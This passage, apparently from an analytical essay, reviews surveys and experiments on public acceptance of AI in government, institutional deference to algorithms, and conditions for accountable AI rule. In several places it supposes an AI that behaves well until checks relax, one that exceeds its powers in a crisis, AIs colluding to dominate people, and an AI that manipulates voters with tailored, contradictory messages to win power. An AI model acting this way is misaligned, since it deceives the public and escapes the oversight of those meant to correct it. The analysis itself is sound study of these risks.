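On how to spend local taxes, 47.8 per cent wanted help from an AI and 28 per cent wanted it from a human, so dislike of machines doesn't explain the refusals. People became less willing to use an AI as it took over more of their own role. About 31 per cent would be comfortable with an AI writing their arguments and 27 per cent with one representing those arguments, but fewer than 10 per cent would send one to a meeting in their place.

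One of the most widely endorsed objections was that "we humans are the ones affected", while the AI is not affected at all. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed with it. A more accurate AI would not answer this objection, because it concerns who has a right to decide. The argument is incomplete, because courts exclude jurors who have a stake in the verdict, and Hibbing and Theiss-Morse found that Americans were drawn to decision-makers with nothing to gain. But people might, without contradiction, want rulers who do not profit privately from a law and still have to live under it.

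The project recruited its participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they were not representative of the world's population. 67 per cent were under 35, and the group was more urban and more used to digital technology than most people. In other surveys, younger people have usually been more open to AI in politics, so a sample with more older people might have refused more often. Participants also read and voted on one another's views, which may have influenced some of their answers.

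### Findings that seem to favour AI rule

Other results from the same project are more favourable to an AI ruler. In the ninth-round report, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its work in 2025, reports that 28 per cent thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. "Established rules" could mean anything from a hospital's booking system to a constitution, so it is hard to know how much power these people had in mind. Still, 28 per cent is a large minority to support such an open-ended power.

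The share of people who think AI could make better decisions has barely changed. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* puts it at nearly 38 per cent in the fourth round, in May 2025. It rose slightly from round to round that year, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, but the 2026 figure is no higher. With about 1,000 people in each round, a difference of three or four points could be chance. AI systems improved a great deal over this period, but that does not seem to have persuaded more people that AI would make better decisions for them.

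Several accounts of the project's work give a much higher figure, 58 per cent, but disagree about what it measures. In *Democracy and AI*, it is the share who thought AI could make better decisions than their local elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which summarises the 2025 results, gives 37 per cent for nearly the same statement and says 58 per cent trusted chatbots more than their representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion and Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) both report that 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28 per cent for elected officials.

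The 58 per cent figure therefore almost certainly measures trust, and the right figure for better decisions is about 37 per cent. The 58 per cent also didn't necessarily trust chatbots *more* than officials, since some people may have trusted both. If 58 per cent trusted their chatbot and 28 per cent trusted officials, the share who trusted only the chatbot could be between 30 and 58 per cent.

An older survey, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), found that 51 per cent of Europeans favoured the more radical step of cutting the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI. Support was 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, while 60 per cent of Americans were opposed. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that the survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, and that 69 per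 cent in Britain and 54 per cent in Germany were opposed. More than 60 per cent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 were in favour, but most people over 55 were against.

The question's wording helps explain this result. The researchers described an AI that would use people's data "to maximise your interests", so respondents did not have to consider whether it would serve them. No real AI could maximise the interests of a pensioner and a student at once. König (2023) points out in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* that some people may just have wanted a smaller parliament. Respondents also had to choose for or against. When the same survey asked whether Europe should side with the United States or China and allowed "I don't know" as an answer, 41 per cent of Europeans chose it.

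Elsewhere in the survey, the researchers told respondents that AI decisions are often more accurate than human ones, then asked whether they would rather have a human or an AI decide certain matters. Only 30 per cent of Europeans chose the AI for their own welfare payments, and 25 per cent chose it for their mortgage. At least a fifth must therefore have wanted to give an AI seats in parliament but not control over their own benefits. They may have expected little from the politicians it would replace, or they may not have thought hard about an unlikely proposal.

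IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports on a survey from two years earlier, in 2019, in which 25 per cent of respondents preferred AI to politicians for important decisions on running the country. The two surveys asked different questions, so the rise from 25 to 51 per cent doesn't show that Europeans had changed their minds.

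### Distrust, belief and consent

These results are easier to reconcile if distrusting politicians, believing AI is competent and consenting to be ruled by it are separate attitudes. A person can think that politicians are dishonest and that an AI would write a better budget, and still not want the AI to have the final say.

| Attitude | Statement | Agreed or chose it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
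| Trust in politicians | Elected officials act in my best interests | 28% | Tech and Social Cohesion |
| Trust in AI | My chatbot acts in my best interests | 58% | Tech and Social Cohesion |
| Belief in AI's competence | AI could make better decisions for me than my representatives | 37% | Collective Intelligence Project |
| Consent to AI power | AI should override rules or authorities for a better outcome | 28% | Collective Intelligence Project |
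| Consent to AI rule | I would most like an AI to make community decisions for me | 3.7% | Collective Intelligence Project |

At most about a tenth of the people who thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives wanted an AI to make community decisions. The rest preferred some other arrangement. Many of them may have thought that they could decide best for themselves, at least with an AI's help.

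Evidence that distrust of politicians makes people want AI rule is mixed. König surveyed 1,115 people in Germany and found that those who were less satisfied with democracy were somewhat more willing to let AI replace politicians, but trust in institutions and a sense of alienation from politics made no detectable difference. Populists, who often despise the political elite, were less willing than others. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, found that people in Britain and Japan who trusted their government more were also more willing to let members of parliament use AI. People who trust the government may also trust it to choose a good system.

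König also found that people who wanted experts to find the best policies were no more willing than others to let AI replace politicians. Opposition was strongest among people who thought democracy should make room for many views and let citizens keep challenging decisions. They seem to object to losing the political process, whatever they think of the AI's answers.

Support depends heavily on how much power the AI would have. König asked about six uses, from routine paperwork to taking decisions for politicians and standing for election. Average support fell as the AI's power grew, and only routine paperwork scored above the midpoint of the scale. Pickering and colleagues found the same pattern among 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support for AI that helped members of parliament decide was 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan. Average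 support for AI that decided instead of them was 1.40 in Britain, where nearly four in five respondents rejected it outright, and 2.21 in Japan.

A good opinion of AI was linked much more strongly to support for AI that assists politicians than to support for AI that replaces them. In Britain, each extra point of agreement that AI has many benefits, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.23 points more support for AI that assists members of parliament, but only 0.08 points more for AI that replaces them. The Japanese figures were similar, at 0.18 and 0.07. Many British respondents gave replacement the lowest possible score, which might explain part of the difference in Britain, but far fewer Japanese respondents did so.

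### The same budget from different decision-makers

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an experiment on whether people judge a budget decision differently depending on who makes it. In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel read about how the European Union (EU) divides up its annual spending. One group read that politicians decided, another that an AI decided alone, and a third that an AI proposed the budget and politicians passed it. All three groups saw the same pie chart of spending.

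People accepted the budget less readily when an AI alone had decided it. They also thought the process was less fair, felt citizens had less say and expected the budget to achieve less. The researchers had predicted that people would expect more from an AI's budget than from one decided by politicians.

| Compared with politicians alone | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' say in the decision | Lower (0.25) | Lower (0.13) |
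| Fairness and suitability of the process | Lower (0.15) | No detectable difference |
| Expected success in reaching the EU's goals | Lower (0.11) | No detectable difference |
| Acceptance of the budget | Lower (0.15) | No detectable difference |

The numbers in brackets are effect sizes, and they are modest on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum. An effect of 0.15 means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about politicians would be more accepting of the budget about 58 per cent of the time. The panel was not representative of Germany, and nobody told participants that the AI was better at budgeting. The experiment shows that people are less accepting of a decision if an AI made it and they know little about how good the AI is. It doesn't show whether they would react the same way to an AI with a long record of success.

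The third group's answers suggest a way for an AI to gain power without losing much support. A vote by politicians removed most of the disadvantage, even though the AI had drawn up the budget. Participants probably imagined politicians who would examine the proposal and reject a bad one. If parliament passed whatever the AI proposed, the AI would in practice decide the budget, but citizens might still judge the process as if politicians were in charge.

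Three British studies in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also found that people wanted AI to advise rather than decide. They wanted it to have much less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and thought it was better suited to decisions with little ideological content.

Even a small share of the votes could give an AI a lot of power. If it had a quarter of the votes and politicians had the rest, its side would win whenever more than a third of the politicians agreed with it. They could outvote it if they were united against it, but politicians are rarely united on a budget.

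### Better performance and loss of control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people respond when AI makes government work better. In the study, 1,198 people in Britain each read three short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. Human officials did the work in some descriptions, and in others AI took over routine tasks and brought clear benefits. Reading about these benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also strengthened people's feeling that they were losing control over important decisions, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

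Some descriptions gave the same benefits and added a drawback: the state could no longer manage without the AI, people could not properly challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them. The average score for loss of control rose from 4.14 with human officials to about 5.4, and trust in government fell below its level with human officials. The increase in the loss-of-control score was more than twice as large as the gain in trust from the benefits alone, relative to how much people's answers varied. About two-thirds of people who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

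Nobody read a similar paragraph about the faults of human officials, who can also be slow to explain themselves and hard to challenge, so the comparison may exaggerate how much people would prefer human officials in practice. But all three drawbacks would probably be worse with a superintelligence. The better it governed, the more a country would depend on it, and the harder it would be for anyone to follow or dispute its reasoning. Wuttke and colleagues call this kind of pattern "failure by success".

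Pickering and colleagues describe a British experiment by Horvath and colleagues in which people were more supportive of AI public services that were accurate and transparent and allowed appeals. People were less supportive when private companies were involved. A superintelligence could easily be accurate, but appealing its decisions would be of little use if only another AI could assess them.

AI can also make people more willing to accept decisions that it did not make. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026), an AI interviewed people about their experiences of a policy issue, and an interactive display showed those experiences alongside predicted support for different policies. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences, but using the display still increased their trust, their understanding of others and their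 sense that the process was legitimate. A parliament or an AI ruler could use such a tool to explain a budget to people who had opposed it.

### Polls about superintelligence

The AI in most of these studies is far less capable than a superintelligence. But in late September 2026, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered American voters about AI that was smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight per cent opposed companies building such a system, and 61 per cent believed that humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

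*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked to choose, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Many people may therefore care at least as much about who controls a superintelligence as about its goals. Consistent with this, only 24 per cent had much or some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

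These polls measure fear of AI and opposition to its development, which are different from refusal to obey it. Someone might want to stop companies from building a superintelligence but accept the authority of one built by a government they trusted. Others might expect to lose control and comply only because they saw no way to resist, which would not be acceptance.

### From answers to behaviour

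Survey answers are probably a fair guide to how people would vote in a referendum on AI rule held soon. Consistent with those answers, an AI candidate lost the 2018 election for mayor of Tama, a city in the Tokyo area. But the technology was much weaker then, so voters may have been rejecting that system or an unfamiliar candidate rather than AI rule in general.

The answers are a much poorer guide to whether people would obey an AI that was already in office. Having a human make community decisions for them was the first choice of only 8.4 per cent of people in the Global Dialogues, yet most citizens obey laws that human politicians make. People often treat arrangements they would not have chosen as binding. If parliament lawfully gave an AI control of the budget, many citizens who had opposed the change might still pay the taxes it set, because they accepted parliament's right to make the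 appointment.

Opinions could also shift as people learn more. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes a field experiment in which learning about risks such as racial bias reduced people's support for AI in government, and the researchers concluded that attitudes were not fixed. Experience of a reliable AI might increase support, although Wuttke and colleagues' results suggest that even good experiences could leave people feeling less in control.

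Survey respondents also give up nothing by refusing AI rule. Participants in the Global Dialogues had to assume that AI was more accurate, but they weren't told how many innocent people it would spare from prison. Some who said that an AI should never set a criminal sentence might change their minds if they knew that number, while others might keep their answer and accept that more innocent people would be imprisoned. Asking the question with different numbers could show how many people would give up human control for better results, and how much better the results would have to be.

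No survey can include the arguments a superintelligence would make for its own rule. Liu and colleagues found that even an ordinary chatbot could shift people's opinions in a short debate. People's answers today are therefore weak evidence of what they would say after talking to a far more persuasive system every day for years.

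## How institutions come to defer to AI

People who tell pollsters they don't want AI rule could still live under it, because citizens rarely vote on how a court or a ministry makes decisions. Institutions have long left some decisions to people who know more than elected politicians do, usually with conditions.

### Central banks and courts

Many countries leave interest rates to a central bank because politicians are tempted to cut them before an election, even if prices rise faster afterwards. In Britain, the government sets an inflation target of 2 per cent, and a committee of nine at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter to the chancellor. Committee members serve fixed terms and answer questions from members of parliament, and parliament could take back the power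 to set rates by changing the law.

The Bank therefore has authority only over how to reach a goal that elected politicians chose. Viehoff thought experts could have this limited kind of authority even in a divided country. Parliament could offer an AI the same terms, and anyone could still check inflation against the target. But if the AI missed the target and blamed a war abroad, members of parliament would need economists who could tell whether the excuse was true. Rost argues that central banks are accountable because legislators, with economists on their staff, know enough to judge them.

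Courts have been stricter about software. In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from one to ten. It rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited this among his reasons for refusing probation. The company kept its formula secret, so Loomis argued on appeal that he could not check the scores.

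The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) but limited the program's role. Judges may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report containing a score must also carry written warnings, including one that nobody had yet tested the program on Wisconsin's population.

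The court set some of these limits because of the program's weaknesses, and it expected that better tools might remove them. But it also pointed out that sentences have purposes besides preventing new crimes, including retribution. Even with a perfect forecast of Loomis's behaviour, the judge would still have had to decide how much punishment he deserved. A superintelligence could give an opinion on that too, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a judge may defer to one.

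A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, also called *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that the warnings probably won't work. They don't specify how far to discount a score, and judges who can't see the formula can't work this out. A judge may also start from the score and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. But judges don't always defer. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed their decisions at first, then drifted back towards their old habits.

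It can be hard to tell whether a score decided a case. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But if two defendants differ only in their scores, and only the one with the lower score gets probation, the score decided the outcome, even if the judge can truthfully give several other reasons for each decision.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further and let an AI make some decisions itself. In autumn 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not visited a doctor. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it doesn't handle severe acne or drugs taken by mouth. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription. For the next 500, the AI prescribes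 on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample once a week.

A prescription carries a little authority because it allows a pharmacist to supply a drug. The AI gets this authority from the state, and its skill is only the state's reason for granting it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months, leaves all other laws in force and expressly does not endorse the product.

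Stages like these are good at catching frequent mistakes. If the AI made a serious mistake with 3 patients in every 100, doctors would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 patients (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). With 500 patients, they would have the same chance of seeing a mistake that happened 6 times in 1,000. But a parliament would need a century to check an AI's first 100 annual budgets. An AI with harmful goals could also behave well until the checks became less frequent.

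Utah's earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions such as diabetes, met resistance from doctors. Doctors were to check renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board urged officials to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), officials said they looked forward to involving the board more in vetting and oversight.

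About three months into the pilot, an update on the state's page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Officials had a plan for relaxing supervision, but a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal.

### Rost's six conditions

Rost asks whether controls like these could work on a superintelligence. He imagines a fairly favourable case: a single AI has power over one area, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. It tries to do its job, and people have the legal power to override it and must regularly renew its mandate. He then applies six conditions, illustrating each with an existing institution.

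| Condition | What it requires | Existing example | Rost's verdict on a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Its power has a justification that people can assess | The Loomis case | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | It must explain its decisions and face consequences | Central banks | Fails for now, but better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators, appointed for six months | Unsolved, but better technology might help |
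| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' right to object to EU proposals | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Government keeps working if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

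These conditions explain Rost's claim that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have a comparable level of understanding. Citizens cannot assess a justification they cannot follow, or contest a decision if they cannot tell that something is wrong with it. Even Raz's theory requires them to be able to judge a ruler's record, though it does not require them to understand the ruler's reasoning.

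This is also why Rost expects several checks on a superintelligence to fail together. Even if a central bank explains itself badly, a committee can still question its governor and the government can still replace him. Suppose each of three checks has a 10 per cent chance of missing a serious abuse. If the checks are independent, all three will miss it in one case in 1,000. But if they all depend on the same overseers understanding the AI, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the overseers don't, all three will miss it in one case in 10.

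However, some checks do not depend on understanding the AI's decisions. Parliament could make the AI's powers expire every January unless members voted to renew them, and the powers would expire as long as the AI could not prevent it. Without that understanding, members would not know whether to renew, so the rule would do more to limit how long an abuse lasted than to reveal it.

Rost's claim about comparable thinking also seems too broad. Citizens who cannot follow interest-rate decisions can still listen to independent economists. Accountability therefore requires only that someone independent, possibly another AI, can judge the ruler.

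Rost accepts that several AIs with different goals could change his conclusions, especially about resilience and non-domination. If one broke down, another could take over. Each could also look for mistakes in the others' budgets and explain them to parliament, which would help with accountability. But AIs with similar training might share blind spots, and AIs that cooperated could dominate people just as a single AI could. Even rivalry between AIs would not be enough to make people free, just as medieval peasants were not freed by their lord having powerful rivals. Competition would make citizens freer only if they could choose between the AIs or dismiss them all.

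Rival AIs might also be bad at governing together. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* describes an experiment in which AI agents with different goals had to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents accomplished almost nothing of substance. More capable agents would probably do better, but the result is a reason to test such arrangements before relying on them.

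Critics could say that Rost's conditions are rigged, since he takes them from democratic theory and applies them to a ruler whose reasoning nobody can follow. He replies that the conditions don't reject everything, since existing institutions get mixed results. Those results show that the conditions can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are the right test for a superintelligence. Rost also rejects any proposal that fails one condition, while admitting that existing institutions don't satisfy all six perfectly. A parliament would need to know how badly an AI failed compared with the government it already had.

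### An AI minister and AI candidates

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as the country's minister for public procurement. Diella had begun as an assistant on the government's website, and Rama said it would free public tenders from corruption. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running a "virtual minister" rather than appointing Diella, so the legal power stayed with him. Albania's constitution reserves ministerial posts for people who could stand for parliament.

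The state's information technology agency had built Diella with Microsoft, using a model from OpenAI. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional and protested noisily when Diella addressed parliament by video. In December 2025, a court put the agency's director under house arrest during an investigation into rigged tenders. Diella itself was not accused, but the case shows why it matters who runs a system that is supposed to be incorruptible. At the end of 2025, Diella still had a minister's title but no legal powers of its own.

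In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a national AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026.

When AIs have run for election, a human has usually been the legal candidate. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood as "AI Steve" and won 179 votes. The same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make all his decisions, and received 327 of about 11,000 votes. Hobbes would have said that such a promise turned the chatbot's advice into commands. But voters could not have enforced it, and OpenAI shut down Miller's account for breaking its rules on campaigning. If he had won, a company that voters had not elected could have cut off his access to the chatbot.

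AI may gain power by doing work that officials then approve. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to produce and enforce law, and notes that they can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges. A draft becomes law only if a legislature passes it, so the AI has no formal authority.

### Deference that nobody decides on

An official who has to approve 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. In 2014, Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule the program but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. They may often have agreed with it, but some lacked the time to question it or worried that their supervisors would ask them to justify overruling it. Poland stopped using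 the system in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled against the way the government had introduced it.

An AI can also gain power in small, lawful steps. Rost describes a legislature that sees an AI do well in one area and votes to give it another, then another. In a crisis, the AI might exceed its powers and get approval afterwards because it had succeeded. Policy areas overlap, so an AI in charge of public health could reasonably ask for a say in housing. Voters might never be asked whether they want an AI to govern.

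Competition can also push institutions to defer to AI. *Building Political Superintelligence* favours AI in government but notes that requiring a human to approve every decision would lose the benefit of its speed. Two rival countries might each value human control of their army at 2, having a faster army than the other at 3, and having a slower one at −3. If both keep human control, each gets 2. If only one hands its army to AI, it gets 3 and its rival gets −1. If both do, each gets 0. Each country is better off handing over control whatever its rival does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. A treaty could prevent this if each side could check that the other was keeping it.

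The example depends on speed being very valuable. Courts in different countries do not compete as armies do, so a court that took an extra week to reach a verdict would not lose out to a foreign court.

Institutions that use AI for long enough may also lose the ability to manage without it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall. But if officials' judgment declined in the same way, overruling the AI would gradually become a worse idea, even if the AI never improved.

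Jan Kulveit and colleagues combine these pressures into a larger argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They note that states pay attention to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, governments would have much less reason to pay attention. Companies and the media would similarly depend less on human workers and creators, and people who lost influence in one area would find it harder to keep it in the others. Humans could lose control of society in this way without any AI trying to seize it.

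Critics reply that people with trustworthy AIs would see this coming and could ask those AIs how to stop it. *Building Political Superintelligence* describes a personal AI delegate that would monitor council meetings, track what representatives do and claim benefits its owner has overlooked. But it also notes that AI companies control the delegates, so a citizen who asked one to file a complaint against its maker could not be sure that it would.

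History gives mixed evidence on whether people must be economically useful to keep political power. Some governments funded by oil ignore their citizens because they hardly need tax revenue. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and pensioners are influential in many countries although most no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that no state has yet been able to do without nearly all of its citizens. Their argument is best understood as a warning that people would have to rely more on votes and legal rights if their labour no longer protected them.

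Algorithms already have power that nobody voted to give them. Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that search engines, social networks and online markets govern people's relations with one another by determining what they see and whom they can reach. He thinks this power needs justified aims, legitimate procedures and someone with the authority to use it, but he doesn't think it should simply be abolished. People who keep using a search engine haven't accepted its authority in any strong sense, since most have never thought of it as having any.

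### Obedience to robots

Experiments with robots show that machines don't need to be intelligent for people to obey them. In a 2013 study by Derek Cormier and colleagues, participants had to rename computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes, in ever larger batches. When they tried to stop, either a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. Twelve of the 14 people with the human carried on to the end, as did six of the 13 with the robot.

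In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter ordered people to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues published a version in 2023 with a robot as the experimenter, and 90 per cent of participants obeyed it and pressed all ten switches.

People may also keep following a machine that has just made a mistake. Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a room, and half of them saw it lose its way. A few minutes later, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot towards an exit they didn't know instead of leaving the way they had come in.

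These robots had little authority of their own. Participants knew that researchers had put them in charge, and many probably assumed that a university would not let anyone come to harm. Someone following a robot through smoke may also believe that it knows the way. The experiments suggest that people extend their trust in an institution to the machine it uses. People might therefore readily obey an AI that a parliament had appointed, however intelligent it was, but not the same AI without parliament's backing.

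### How persuasive AI is

A superintelligence could also try to talk people into accepting its authority. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, while giving it personal information about the listener made little difference. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

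Chatbots can also change opinions about candidates. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that models became about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive with each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add about 5 points. That is a small shift, but if votes moved by as much, a 48 per cent vote for AI rule would become 53 per cent. A superintelligence might also find methods that no current model uses. But people who had agreed to take part in a study may have listened more patiently than they would to an AI asking for power.

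### Acceptance that a ruler has produced

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a justification for a coercive power doesn't count if the power itself produced that acceptance (*In the Beginning Was the Deed*, 2005). A regime that controls every school and newspaper can raise citizens who sincerely believe it ought to rule them. Their belief gives the regime de facto authority, but it isn't evidence that the regime has a right to rule.

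The principle clearly applies to a superintelligence that is in office and decides what children learn and which news people see. It is harder to apply to an AI that has no power yet and persuades people to appoint it, because it hasn't coerced anyone and human candidates also win power by persuasion.

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested testing a belief by asking whether people would give it up if they understood how they had come to hold it. One AI might win votes by publishing 20 years of forecasts that anyone could check. Its supporters would probably still support it if they understood how it had won them over. Another might test a million messages on simulated citizens and send each real citizen the most effective one, telling pensioners that it would protect pensions and students that it would cut pensions. Its supporters would have good reason to change their minds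 if they found out.

A superintelligence might persuade people that its methods had been honest, so citizens would need independent evidence. Parliament could ask a random sample of citizens not to talk to the AI before the vote and give them only the AI's published record. If 70 per cent of other citizens supported AI rule and only 40 per cent of the sample did, conversations with the AI would account for about 30 points of its support. Either good explanations or manipulation could have produced that difference, so Parliament would also have to publish what the AI had told different people and see whether its support lasted.

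Democracies can teach children to respect democracy without violating Williams's principle, as long as the state is not the only source of citizens' acceptance. Citizens can also read democracy's critics and vote for parties that want to change it. Citizens who got nearly all their news and advice from one AI would have much less protection against that AI shaping what they accept, even if nobody had forbidden them to look elsewhere.

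An AI that fails Williams's test could still have a right to rule on other grounds, such as Raz's service conception. But if its only claim to rule was that people had voted for it, manipulating the vote would invalidate that claim.
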